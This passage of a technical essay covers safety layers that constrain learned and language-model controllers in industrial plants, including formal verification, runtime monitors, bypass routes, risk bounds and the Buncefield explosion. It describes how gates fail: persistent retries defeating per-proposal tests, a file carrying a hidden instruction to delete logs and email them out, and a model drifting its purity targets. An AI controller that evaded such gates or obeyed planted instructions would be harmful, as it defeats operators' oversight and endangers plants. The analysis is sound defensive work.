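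PLCverif's default engine also checks only a set number of scan cycles. At 100 milliseconds per cycle, a check of six cycles covers 0.6 seconds of operation and would miss a fault that appears when a ten-second timer runs out. Dantas and colleagues instead use k-induction, which covers every future cycle by proving that the first k cycles are safe and that any k safe cycles in a row lead to another safe one. PLCverif can also call an engine that gives unlimited proofs, but it is slow on programs with timers. On those programs, the tool from Dantas and colleagues was 400 to 2,000 times faster, and it completed proofs that the PLCverif engine had not finished after two minutes. Their tool supports decimal numbers in a text-based language, but not yet in ladder diagrams, the most widely used PLC notation.

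### Proofs that include the plant

These checks let the sensor readings take any value. They can prove that a PLC commands the inlet valve to shut whenever the reading is 2.88 m or more, but not that the tank stays below 3.00 m, because the program contains no description of how fast the tank fills.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for models that combine a control program with differential equations for the plant. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) reports that every proof passes through a core of fewer than 2,000 lines, so a bug elsewhere in the tool may prevent it from finding a proof but should not let a false one through. Keeping the core small applies Anderson's size condition to the verifier. The prover still relies on outside software for some arithmetic, which users must trust or check separately.

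Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019), in *HyPLC*, applied KeYmaera X to a water-treatment testbed. The original code closed an inlet valve when the water level reached a trigger point engineers chose by experiment. KeYmaera X found cases in which the tank overflowed because the code did not account for how fast water could flow in between scans. The repaired code closes the valve if the current inflow could fill the remaining height within one scan. The team's tool then translated the repaired model into PLC code, using rules the team had proved to preserve safety.

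The repaired rule would not protect the tank in the earlier example. The proof is correct for Garcia and colleagues' model, in which the valve shuts instantly, but that tank's valve takes 5 seconds to close. With a reading every second and an inflow of 0.02 m per second, the rule leaves the valve open at 2.98 m. A second later the level is 3.00 m and the valve starts to close, and the level can reach 3.10 m by the time it has closed.

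Garcia and colleagues also compared the repaired code with four days of records from the testbed. In 238 of about 40,000 stretches of operation, the actuators' behavior differed from what the repaired code would have commanded, mostly during start-up and near the switching levels. These were not failures of the proof, because the testbed was not running that code. But the records include a period of manual operation, and a proof about a PLC's program does not apply while a person is operating the valves.

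ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, addresses the mismatch between model and plant by generating runtime monitors from the safety proof. One monitor sits between the controller and the actuator and replaces any command that the proof does not cover with a fallback, so it is an action gate with a machine-checked admissible set. A second monitor checks whether the plant has moved as the equations predicted. In Platzer's example, the model is a bouncing ball that loses no energy, so the monitor reports a violation when a real ball bounces a little lower each time. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to plants whose sensors do not reveal the whole state.

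In the tank example, the second monitor would detect that the level was still rising after the command to shut the valve. By then, an overflow might already be unavoidable. Monitoring the model is therefore a good way to discover that a proof no longer applies, but the safety layer still needs a margin for a slow valve.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* allows the model to contain unknown quantities, such as how strongly a train's brakes respond. Besides the usual conditions on the loop invariant, an expert must prove in advance that some permitted action always exists and that better knowledge of the unknowns never reclassifies a safe state as unsafe. During operation, the shield estimates the unknowns from noisy measurements and allows bolder actions as its estimates narrow. Because the measurements are noisy, the shield guarantees safety only with probability at least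 1 − ε, where the designer chooses ε in advance. In simulated tests, the shielded agents never crashed, while unshielded agents learning to avoid other aircraft crashed 987 times on average during training. The guarantee holds only if the real plant is one the model allows for.

The methods make different assumptions:

| Method | Plant model | Compiler | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLCverif | None; inputs can take any value | Manufacturer's compiler assumed correct | Fixed cycle time |
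| HyPLC | Equations for the tank levels, with instant valves | Proof covers translation to PLC code, but not the manufacturer's compiler | One task, with a known maximum scan interval |
| KeYmaera X with VeriPhy | Equations, checked against measurements during operation | Proof extends to machine code | Whatever cycle time the model specifies |
| Adaptive shield | Equations with unknown parts, estimated from measurements | Proof covers the algorithm, not the compiled program | A known maximum time between decisions |

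Anderson wanted compilers to be certified or their output to be checked independently. VeriPhy, which turns KeYmaera X models into working software, does this by using CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. It also handles the mismatch between the exact real numbers in the proofs and the arithmetic computers use. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) lists other verified compilers, including one for Lustre, a language for control software, and *HELIX* (2026) extends verified compilation to more control systems. None of these compilers accepts the standard PLC languages as input, so most plants still rely on the manufacturer's compiler.

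These proofs also rely on the manufacturer's library functions, whose code is often secret. For GSI, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had to write a substitute of about 100 lines for one such function, using its manual and its behaviour in a simulator. The substitute matched the original in every scenario they simulated, but it could still differ in others. All of these proofs also assume that the processor works.

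### Keeping the learned controller out

The simplest way to prevent a bypass is to run the safety layer on its own processor, with its own memory, power supply and sensors, and to wire the actuator to that processor alone. An inspector can then trace the cables to confirm much of the no-bypass condition. CERN's access system works roughly this way, with dedicated safety PLCs for each zone, each access point and the accelerator as a whole.

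The learned controller may still need information from the layer, such as how close the plant is to a trip. A one-way link can supply this, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at the layer's end and only a receiver at the controller's end, so that the controller cannot send anything back over it. A priority switch does not need to read the proposed action, so the learned controller's command can pass through a relay that the layer operates.

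An action gate has to read the learned controller's proposal, so it needs a channel from the controller to the gate, which is the risky direction. The designer can restrict that channel by having the gate accept only one number, in a fixed format, at fixed times, and treat a late or malformed message as a rejected proposal. The NRC's 2007 guidance also calls for handling communications on a separate processor, so that faulty messages cannot interrupt the safety function.

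Cost or space sometimes forces the learned controller and the safety layer onto one computer. An operating system can then give each program its own region of memory, but a flaw in the operating system can break that separation. seL4, a very small operating system core, has a machine-checked proof of correctness. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020) uses seL4 for this separation and reports a demonstration on a drone's flight control system, though some of the components running on top of seL4 were unverified. For cheap microcontrollers, *Femto-Containers* (2022) confines each small program with an interpreter and a checker that together take about 500 lines of C, short enough for its developers to verify formally. Some Simplex prototypes use a hypervisor, which divides one computer into several virtual ones.

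Separate memory does not help if the programs share variables on purpose. Several applications on one PLC may use a common table of values, and any of them could overwrite a trip's set point with an ordinary assignment. *MARS* (2026) is about detecting such unauthorised changes. Where the PLC supports it, preventing them is better. The learned controller only needs permission to write to one variable, its own proposal.

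The safety layer can also go at the last point that a command passes on its way out. Pearce, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2020), in *Smart I/O Modules for Mitigating Cyber-Physical Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, built enforcers into the PLC's input and output modules, the hardware that connects it to sensors and actuators. Everything that runs on the PLC, including malware, is upstream of the check. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues had earlier developed this two-way enforcement for pacemakers, with rules that depend on both the device's signals and the heart's. However, a module can only check signals that reach it. If the inlet valve and the level sensor connect to different modules, or if a motor takes its commands over a network, the enforcer needs extra wiring.

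### Proving that the layer is fast enough

A PLC can take up to two scan cycles to respond to a changed reading. If the reading changes just after the PLC has copied its inputs, the PLC doesn't pick up the change until the next cycle, and it may need most of that cycle to run the program and update its output. CERN's interlock runs every 300 milliseconds, so one PLC could take up to 600 milliseconds, plus any time for messages between PLCs. In the tank, each extra 100 milliseconds adds 2 mm to the required margin.

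To quantify the delay, engineers need the program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a given processor for any input. Measurement alone can miss the slowest case, so analysis tools bound the longest path through the code using a model of the processor's timing. The bound is easy to find for a few comparisons and harder for a projection, which has to solve an optimisation problem. A designer can cap the solver's steps and apply the fallback if it has not finished by then. The adaptive shield added at most 15 percent to total running time in training, but an average overhead like this does not limit the time for any single decision.

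A learned controller can slow the safety layer down without altering its memory. If a neural network runs on another core of the same chip, it competes with the safety layer for access to memory. If this delays one of the tank's readings by 2 seconds, the level can rise from just under 2.88 m to 2.94 m before the layer responds, and to 3.04 m before the valve has closed. Running the safety layer on a separate processor prevents this delay.

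Most PLCs also have a watchdog, a timer that the program must reset every cycle. If the program overruns, the timer expires and puts the outputs into a preset state. This protects against violations of the timing assumption in the proofs if the preset state is safe and the margin includes the watchdog's timeout.

### How a bypass appears later

A plant can meet all of these conditions on its first day and later violate them through routine work. Maintenance overrides are the most familiar cause. For example, a technician who wants to test a level sensor without stopping production sets the safety layer to ignore it. CERN's verified formula permits such overrides by counting a door as safe if it is closed or its bypass variable is on. The PLCverif proof that the program follows this formula therefore remains valid even when every bypass is on and every door is open.

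Suppose a trip fails on one demand in 100, and an override disables it for 8 hours a month, or 1.1 percent of the time. If demands arrive at random, the chance of having no protection when one comes roughly doubles, from 1 percent to 2.1 percent. The true figure may be higher, because maintenance work can cause demands.

Good practice is to require a key switch and a written permit for a bypass, to show an alarm while it is active, and to make it expire automatically in case somebody forgets it. The plant also needs substitute protection during the bypass, such as an operator who watches an independent gauge and can stop the flow. If the trip uses three sensors, technicians can bypass one and leave the other two working.

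Anderson's point about exemptions suggests a further precaution for learned controllers. Disabling the trip would make the learned controller part of the protection, and nobody has verified it for that role. Until the trip is restored, the plant should hand over to a conventional controller or limit the learned one to commands that are safe without the trip. The learned controller must have no way to disable the trip.

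Configuration tools are a less visible way to bypass the safety layer. Engineers often program the ordinary controllers and the safety layer from the same workstation, so software that installs new neural-network weights from there may also be able to replace the safety layer's program using valid credentials. For nuclear plants, the NRC's 2007 guidance calls for a physical barrier, such as an unplugged cable or a key switch that breaks the circuit. A lock that depends on software alone does not meet the guidance.

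Settings need the same protection as code. The CERN function that PLCverif checked in 41 seconds has 94 configuration words, some of which record which doors exist. The proof covers every possible configuration, including one that omits a door, so someone still has to check that the configured doors match those in the building.

Owners may also want to let a learned system tune the layer to reduce unnecessary trips, and even a harmless-looking setting can then remove the protection. If the learned system smooths a noisy level signal with a filter that has a 10-second time constant, the reading of a steadily rising level lags 0.20 m behind the true level, which is more than the tank's entire 0.12 m margin.

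In the adaptive shield, the learned part can influence a limit but cannot set it. It chooses which measurements to combine and how to divide a fixed allowance for error among the estimates. It must choose without seeing the measured values, because otherwise it could discard unfavourable ones. A separate module then calculates the limit, and the safety proof covers every choice the learned part could make.

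Finally, the plant can change after the layer is verified. If a contractor adds a second pump that fills the tank through its own pipe, the layer's program, proof and settings stay the same, but the learned controller may now have a route to the tank that the layer does not control. Engineers can look for such routes by shutting down the plant, sending a forbidden command from the learned controller's computer and watching whether anything moves. This test only covers the routes somebody thought of, so engineers also need a list of everything that can change the tank's level, and they have to check that list again after each modification.

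## What stays guaranteed when the learned controller is wrong?

A sound safety layer keeps the plant inside the limits it enforces, however badly the learned controller behaves. Some risk of crossing those limits remains, but it does not depend on the controller. Everything else the owner wants from the plant, such as output and product quality, still depends on the controller.

The tank theorem gave an absolute guarantee because it assumed that the sensor's error never exceeds a fixed amount and that the plant always behaves as modelled. In practice, sensors sometimes drift beyond their specified error limits, and valves sometimes stick. The strongest current result for this situation is a September 2026 theorem by Wan and colleagues, which bounds the remaining risk and traces it to its sources.

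### Where the remaining risk comes from

In each cycle, the safety layer in this design first estimates the plant's state as a region, such as "the level is between 2.77 m and 2.83 m". It then computes the admissible set, which should contain only actions that are safe from every state in that region. As before, an action is safe if it keeps the plant in the recoverable set, where the fallback can still protect it. The layer then lets the learned controller's proposed action through only if it is in the admissible set.

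This can go wrong in three ways:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| State estimation, Γ | At some point in the run, the true state lies outside the region | The sensor reads 0.05 m too low, but the layer allows for only 0.03 m |
| Admission computation, ε | In one cycle, the layer admits an action that is unsafe from some state in the region | A simulation with random inputs happens to miss the case in which the tank overflows |
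| Residual design risk, η | The safety argument for the plant and its fallback turns out to be false | The inlet valve jams open |

The theorem states that

probability of a violation ≤ Γ + (sum of ε over all cycles) + η

Γ and η each cover the whole run, while ε applies to one cycle at a time.

If none of these failures happens during a run, every executed action is either safe from the plant's true state or is the fallback, applied while it can still protect the plant, so the plant stays within its limits. A violation therefore requires at least one of the failures, which means the probability of a violation is at most the sum of the failures' separate probabilities. This bound holds even if the failures have a common cause, such as a power surge that disturbs both the sensor and the valve.

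For example, suppose the tank's estimation risk over a year is 1 in 1,000, its design risk is 2 in 1,000 and its admission risk is zero. The chance of an overflow that year is then at most 3 in 1,000, whichever learned controller runs the pump.

### Why the controller does not appear in the sum

Like the earlier theorem, this one holds even if the controller is hostile or is replaced halfway through a run. Wan and colleagues also let the controller see the admissible set before it chooses, plan its choices over the whole run, and know the plant's true state, which the layer can only estimate. The bound stays the same in all these cases.

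The controller can still affect the plant only by picking an action from the admissible set. If the set contains an unsafe action, a hostile controller with full information will pick it. In the worst case, the chance of executing an unsafe proposal therefore equals the chance that the set contains an unsafe action. A layer meant to work with every possible controller has to keep that chance low.

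The three risk figures must also hold for every controller, which is hard to ensure for state estimation. Suppose engineers measured the level sensor's errors over two years in which the old controller kept the tank between 1 m and 2 m. A new controller runs it at 2.5 m, where foam interferes with the sensor. The old error statistics no longer apply, so the new controller has raised the risk even though it never proposed a forbidden action. A region calculated from a hard limit on the sensor's error avoids this problem, provided that the limit holds at every level the tank can reach.

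Two common shortcuts also make Γ look smaller than it is. The first is to treat each measurement separately. If a plant has 13 measurements, each with a range that has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 ranges are right together is only 51 percent. The second is to quote the accuracy at a single moment. A region with a 95 percent chance of being right at any given moment will probably be wrong at some point in a long run, so Γ has to cover the whole run. Some plants have a more basic problem because no sensor can distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one.

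### Why testing each proposal separately can fail

Many designs skip the admissible set and test each proposal as it arrives. Wan and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose every available action is unsafe and the layer's statistical test wrongly passes an unsafe action 5 percent of the time. A controller that makes one proposal has a 5 percent chance of having it approved.

Learned controllers often make more than one. A language model may try again after a refusal, or a planner may generate many candidates and use the first that passes. The chance that the test correctly refuses k proposals in a row is 0.95^k, so the chance that it passes at least one is

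1 − 0.95^k

This comes to 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The controller does not have to be hostile, only persistent.

These figures assume that the test's errors on different proposals are independent, as they might be if each proposal depended on a different noisy measurement. If one faulty reading causes all the errors, the test is wrong about every proposal or about none, and 50 tries are no riskier than one. The risk is highest if the errors never coincide, because the chances then add up to 50 percent after 10 tries and 100 percent after 20. Unless the owner knows how the errors are related, they can infer little about the risk per cycle from a 5 percent error rate per proposal.

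Limiting the number of proposals per cycle limits the risk. With at most 10 proposals and an error rate of 0.5 percent for each, the risk per cycle is at most 5 percent, regardless of how the errors are related. It is better to compute the whole admissible set before looking at any proposal. If there is a 5 percent chance that the set contains an unsafe action, checking 50 proposals against it does not raise the risk above 5 percent. That risk would still be far too high for a plant that runs thousands of cycles a day.

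### What a deterministic check buys

The admission risk is the only term that grows with every cycle. Suppose a layer computes its admissible set with random simulations and gets it wrong once in a million cycles. The tank's layer runs every second, so ε sums to about 31.5 over the year's 31.5 million cycles. That bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Even over an eight-hour shift, the sum is 2.9 percent, nearly ten times the tank's other risks for a whole year.

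A deterministic check can remove the ε term by using a fixed calculation to confirm that an action is safe from every state in the estimated region. The tank's layer already does this when it lowers the trip point by 0.03 m to allow for sensor error. If the calculation is correct, it is correct in every cycle, so ε is zero and the bound shrinks to Γ + η.

A programming mistake could still make the calculation wrong, but engineers can look for one before the plant starts up. A random check has a new chance of being wrong every second the plant runs.

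Determinism is not enough by itself. The test in the counterexample could be deterministic, comparing one noisy measurement with a fixed threshold, and still fail because it does not cover every state the plant might be in.

In this design, better sensors shrink the estimated region, so more actions may qualify as safe from every state in it. The owner can then give the controller more freedom at the same level of risk.

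### Replacing the model without repeating the proof

Owners will want to retrain a learned controller as they collect more data, but retraining can make it less safe. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that retraining to fix one fault changes the controller's behaviour everywhere and may introduce new faults. They also warn against blocking only the last step before a violation, since the action that caused it may have come much earlier. The definition of a safe action above addresses this by requiring that the fallback can still work after the action.

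If the safety layer is sound, it refuses any unsafe proposal caused by a new fault in the controller, so the fault does not lead to a violation. Under the theorem, the owner can therefore retrain or replace the controller without a new safety argument, as long as the state estimation, the admission check and the fallback stay the same.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, tested this idea on software agents that work with files. Their filter describes the system's state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write, and lists the actions allowed in each state. They used 4,000 recorded episodes of a simple scripted agent to calculate an upper limit on the chance of irreversible harm. This limit holds for every controller behind the filter.

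They also used the same records to calculate a risk ceiling for the scripted agent alone, which was zero and ruled out no actions. That was accurate for the scripted agent, but a hostile controller with the same permissions caused harm in every repetition. The filter designed for all controllers stopped the hostile one completely while blocking only 4.2 percent of possible state-action combinations.

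Next, they put seven controllers behind that filter without adjusting it. One was the scripted agent, and the others were three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, each at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, including 39 in which a file contained a hidden instruction to delete important logs and email them out. Without the filter, between zero and 84.7 percent of episodes ended in harm, depending on the controller, while none of the 1,050 episodes with the filter did. For any one controller, 150 harmless episodes show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harm is below 2 percent.

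The result applies only partly to industrial plants. Baheri and Wei assume that the agent can stop safely at any time, which is true of a program that edits files but not of a reactor in mid-reaction. Their certificate also requires the environment, the interface, the permissions, the description of the state and the definition of harm to stay the same. Under the old safety case, a plant owner could install new network weights but could not give the new model control of a second valve. Wan and colleagues cover only a single gate, so a plant with separate gates on different actuators would need a new calculation.

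### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not ensure that the controller finishes its task because, as Baheri and Wei note, the filter cannot make the controller competent. At the less random setting, the smallest Qwen2.5 model began every episode with a forbidden command and never completed the task, though it never did any harm. The largest model succeeded in 55.3 percent of episodes with or without the filter. The filter raised the medium-sized model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 percent, because a refusal sent the model back to a step it had skipped.

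Product quality can suffer too. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) simulated a column that separates a mixture into two products. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets for conventional controllers to follow. A deterministic gate simulated the next 30 minutes under each new pair of targets. If the simulation broke any of nine limits, the gate rejected the new targets and kept the last pair it had accepted.

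In one test, the flow into the column rose by 20 percent. In six of ten runs without the gate, the model changed its targets from the specified purity to values that matched the drifting plant. In one such case, the impurity in the bottom product was heading for 69 percent, against a specification of 1 percent. The gate held it just under the safety limit of 3 percent, which was still nearly three times the specified impurity.

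The gate let the drift begin because each early target, taken alone, was safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted target had also drifted, so the fallback kept the product off specification. Any fallback that reuses the learned controller's earlier choices has this weakness.

Improving the controller worked better than relying on the gate. Rosenthal added one instruction to the model's prompt to clear up an ambiguity about its goal, and the drift disappeared in all ten runs. The median total deviation from the specification over an hour was 6.40 with neither the gate nor the new instruction, 0.49 with the gate, and 0.13 with the new instruction.

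A plant can also be safe because it has stopped running. The target purity for the column's top product was 99 percent, the same as the safety limit, so any overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, the gate rejected this target and had no earlier one to use instead, so all 50 runs ended in the first cycle. Setting the target at the limit caused 534 of the gate's 590 interventions in the main experiment. The obvious remedy is to set the target slightly inside the limit. The simulation was also an easier test for the gate than a real plant would be, because the gate made its predictions with an exact copy of the column.

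Finally, the guarantee covers only the harms that someone wrote limits to prevent. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) describes a language model that operates a building's dampers, cooling valve and fan. Software clips any out-of-range command, but this does not guarantee comfort, adequate ventilation, stability or low energy use. Similarly, the tank's layer would let a controller switch the pump on and off every second until the motor burned out, because the level would never reach 3.00 m. To prevent that, the owner would need to limit how often the pump can start and check that the fallback respects both limits.

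### A rule-based check on a language model's advice

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) tests a layer that checks a language model's proposals against written rules. The model can observe the plant and suggest actions, but deterministic software decides whether to carry them out.

Some of the rules come from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, the drawing that shows every vessel, pipe, valve and sensor and how they connect. The software uses the diagram to check that the equipment named in a proposal exists and can be operated, and that the action is consistent with the equipment's fail-safe position. It also checks what the action would affect downstream, and compares each proposal with a list of forbidden actions written for that process.

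Schall used five simulated scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard model of a chemical plant, and the other two involved a polymer reactor and a dryer. In one experiment, Schall wrote 43 proposals to test which errors the software would catch. In another, a language model produced proposals in 50 runs, and between 10 and 70 percent of runs included unsafe ones. Within the categories it covered, the software caught every faulty proposal in both experiments.

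This result applies only to "covered" proposals, meaning those that fail a check against the diagram or appear on the forbidden list. Suppose an overheating reactor needs its cooling valve 60 percent open and the model proposes 20 percent. The valve exists and can move, so the proposal passes unless it is on the forbidden list. The diagram shows that the valve feeds the cooling jacket, but not how fast the reaction produces heat.

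A deterministic program should catch every error its rules cover, so the experiments are good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly but weak evidence that the rules are sufficient. In the theorem's terms, they support an admission risk of zero for the written rules, but they do not measure the design risk, which includes missing rules. Catching every covered error also does not show that false alarms are rare, since a program that rejected every proposal would get the same score.

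A model that makes unsafe proposals in up to 70 percent of runs would force the safety layer to intervene often, and each intervention is another chance for the layer to fail.

### Language models ranked by selectors

In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) use priorities instead of checking each proposal. Several language models each handle one requirement, and selectors determine which model's request reaches the equipment. The test case is dairy barn ventilation.

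Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, explains how selectors work in such a barn, using conventional controllers. The cows need carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million (ppm) and a temperature between 5 and 20 °C. A fan, which normally runs at 50 percent, removes both carbon dioxide and heat. Three controllers each request a fan speed, one to prevent cold, one to prevent heat and one to limit carbon dioxide. The selectors combine the requests:

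fan speed = max( min(50%, cold request), heat request, carbon dioxide request )

On a cold night, the cold controller might output 20 percent to keep heat in, while the carbon dioxide controller outputs 46 percent. The first selector takes the minimum of 50 and 20, which is 20. The second takes the maximum of 20 and 46, so the fan runs at 46 percent and the barn gets colder. Carbon dioxide takes priority because its selector is the last one before the fan.

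A more elaborate version adds a heater and two emergency limits, 0 °C and 3,000 ppm. In Skogestad's model, the system gives up its requirements in a fixed order as the weather gets colder:

| Outdoors | Indoors | Carbon dioxide | Requirements given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 7.2 °C | 950 ppm | None |
| −10 °C | 2.6 °C | 1,000 ppm | 5 °C minimum |
| −20 °C | 0.0 °C | 1,492 ppm | 5 °C minimum, 1,000 ppm maximum |
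| −40 °C | −6.4 °C | 3,000 ppm | All except the 3,000 ppm maximum |

Nogueira and Skogestad replaced the conventional controllers with language-model agents, each with its own variable, target, priority and selector type. The agents used a small Qwen 2.5 model on a consumer graphics card and made a decision every five minutes. Over four simulated days of mixed-season weather, they produced a record of the barn's operation that gave a written reason for each decision and could serve as an operator's logbook. The selectors settled every conflict by fixed priority, whatever the agents wrote. In a second version, a Claude model coordinated the agents instead, so the argument from determinism applies only to the version with fixed rules.

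Even with fixed rules, selectors guarantee only the ranking of the requests, not that the top-ranked request is right. Suppose it is −10 °C outside and the carbon dioxide agent mistakenly requests 10 percent instead of 46, while the cold agent requests 20 percent. The selectors correctly choose 20 percent. In Skogestad's model of a barn with 80 cows, carbon dioxide would then settle at about 1,700 ppm, well over the normal limit.

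A conventional controller is much less exposed to this error because it computes its request from the measurement with a fixed formula. The designer could keep the conventional carbon dioxide controller and include its request in the final maximum with the agents' requests. The agents could then run the fan faster than that controller requests, but never slower.

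## How can the safety layer itself be wrong?

A safety layer can run its program correctly and still fail to prevent an accident. It takes readings from the plant, compares them with a list of limits and responds if necessary. The readings may not show the danger, the list may omit a hazard, or the response may itself do harm. Proving that the program follows its specification does not rule out any of these failures.

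### When a safe state and a dangerous one look alike

A safety layer has only measurements of the plant to work from. Suppose a proposed action is safe in one state of the plant but unsafe in another. Wan and colleagues prove that no layer can accept the action in the first state and reject it in the second if both states produce the same measurements.

Let α be the chance that the layer admits an unsafe action in the dangerous state, and β the chance that it refuses the safe action in the safe state. The third quantity, δ, measures how well the layer can distinguish the two states. For any event the layer could observe, such as "the reading is below 2.8 m", compare its probability in the two states. δ is the largest difference that any event gives. It is 0 if the measurements behave identically in both states and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem is

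α + β + δ ≥ 1

In the dangerous state, the layer admits the action with probability at most α. Moving to the safe state changes the probability of any event in the layer by at most δ, so the layer admits the action there with probability at most α + δ. By the definition of β, the probability of admission in the safe state is 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which rearranges to the theorem.

Suppose δ is 0.2 and the owner tolerates a 1 percent chance of missing the danger. Then β is at least 0.79, so when the action would have been safe, the layer must still refuse it at least 79 percent of the time. The theorem holds for any algorithm, deterministic or random, because the proof doesn't depend on how the layer decides.

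In the tank with an open valve, the recoverable set ends at 2.90 m, and a pump at full speed adds 0.02 m each second. Another second at full speed is therefore safe at a level of 2.875 m but unsafe at 2.885 m. If the sensor's random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 m, a single reading gives a δ of about 0.2 between those levels. By the theorem, the layer must then refuse at least 79 percent of the time at the lower, safe level. Even the best possible test on one such reading refuses about 97 percent of the time there.

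Those refusals do little harm, because the two levels are only a centimetre apart and the owner loses very little of the tank's capacity. The harm is much greater when the states that look alike are far apart, as when a frozen gauge shows the same number for a half-full tank and an overflowing one.

More readings can help. With 25 independent readings of a still tank, δ rises to about 0.79 and the minimum refusal rate falls to about 20 percent. But if the tank were filling at full speed, its level would rise half a metre while the layer took those readings. Repeating measurements also doesn't help if no available measurement can distinguish between two states. Control theorists have known about this extreme case, where δ equals 0, since the 1980s. Wan and colleagues add the minimum refusal rate for states that are partly distinguishable.

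They list three ways to work within the limit. The designer can exclude the dangerous state in advance, for instance by supplying the tank from a vessel too small to overfill it. The layer can restrict itself to actions that are safe in both states, as the tank's sensor margin does. If no proposed action is safe in both, the layer can hand over to the fallback, but this works only if the fallback is safe in both states, which the theory assumes and does not prove. An owner who is willing to accept a stated amount of risk has more options, and a better sensor raises δ.

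### Buncefield: a frozen gauge and a missing padlock

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, describes two safeguards. One was a gauge that displayed the tank's fuel level in the control room and fed three alarms. The other was an independent switch, set above the highest alarm, that was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines automatically.

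At 3:05 am the gauge stuck while the tank continued to fill. All three alarms depended on the gauge, so none sounded. The switch also failed. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from the roof, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded shortly after 6:01, by which time more than 250,000 litres had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire burned for five days.

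The gauge reading alone could not show whether the level was safe or the tank was overflowing, but other measurements could have. The supervisors had no independent display of the flow in that pipeline and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Even at the lower rate, a gauge that stayed still for ten minutes would have missed about 90 cubic metres, if all the petrol was going into that tank. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, says a similar check was already installed but apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912. On either account, nothing alerted the supervisors to the mismatch.

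The switch had full authority to close the valves, but its trip condition could never become true. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock was meant to stop tampering, so they left it off. After each periodic test, the lever either stayed in the inoperable position or was free to fall into it, so the tests that should have revealed a failed switch helped disable it. All night, the system satisfied the formula that the fallback runs whenever the trip condition holds, because the condition never held.

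The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, but the site's defect log did not record the pattern. In 2004, the tank had also stayed in service for about three months after staff knew its previous switch had failed. A learned controller that relied on the same gauge would not have helped, because the reading would have shown room to spare in the tank.

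### Hazards missing from the list

Even with perfect sensors, a safety layer can be wrong because its list of limits is incomplete. Engineers often build this list by asking what happens when each component fails, such as when a valve sticks or a pump stops. Safety engineers who use systems theory, most prominently Nancy Leveson, object that accidents also happen when components work as designed but interact unsafely. A list based only on component failures will miss those accidents.

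A safety layer can miss a hazard even when every component works. Suppose operators feed one ingredient into the batch reactor gradually, and reacting a full charge of it at once would heat the tank by 100 °C. The layer caps the feed rate and limits the temperature to 95 °C. A learned controller runs the reactor at 60 °C, where the reaction is slow, and feeds the ingredient at a permitted rate until 40 percent of a full charge has built up unreacted. The process stays within both limits during this time. If the material then reacts faster than the cooling jacket can remove the heat, the temperature could reach 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 100 °C. A temperature trip would act only after the runaway had started.

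At 80 °C with 10 percent unreacted, the same calculation gives 90 °C, so the hotter reactor is the safer one. The missing limit applies to a combination of quantities:

temperature + 100 × unreacted fraction ≤ 95

A thermometer can't measure the unreacted fraction, so the layer would have to estimate it from the amount fed in and the heat released so far. A plant could run for years without a limit on this fraction if its conventional controller always held the reactor at 80 °C. The missing limit would start to matter if a learned controller ran the reactor cooler because that earned it more reward.

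The safety theorem still holds in this example, but the safe set as defined includes states that lead to harm. Testing the layer against its own limits would not reveal the error.

Limits on outcomes are less vulnerable to this objection than lists of forbidden commands. A trip on the tank's level works whether the level rises because of a stuck valve, a bad neural network or a combination that nobody foresaw. Outcome limits cannot help with quantities that nobody measures.

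Engineers using STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, look for such gaps by asking how each command could be dangerous if the controller gives it, withholds it, gives it at the wrong time, keeps it up too long, or stops it too soon. Asking when opening the reactor's cooling valve is dangerous could lead them to the cold reactor with its store of unreacted material. But even a careful analysis cannot prove that the list is complete.

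Buncefield also supports the systems view. The Competent Authority found that the gauge and the switch were both unreliable, and that each one's unreliability made the site depend more on the other. Supervisors routinely relied on the gauge's alarms to tell them when a tank was full, so when the alarms didn't sound, they had no reason to check. An engineer studying the gauge and the switch separately could easily have missed both problems.

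### When the response causes the harm

After the safety layer trips, it has to issue a safe command. Closing the inlet prevents a tank from overflowing at any level in the recoverable set, but some plants have no command that is always safe. For example, a reactor feedwater valve may have to be open in some emergencies and closed in others, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

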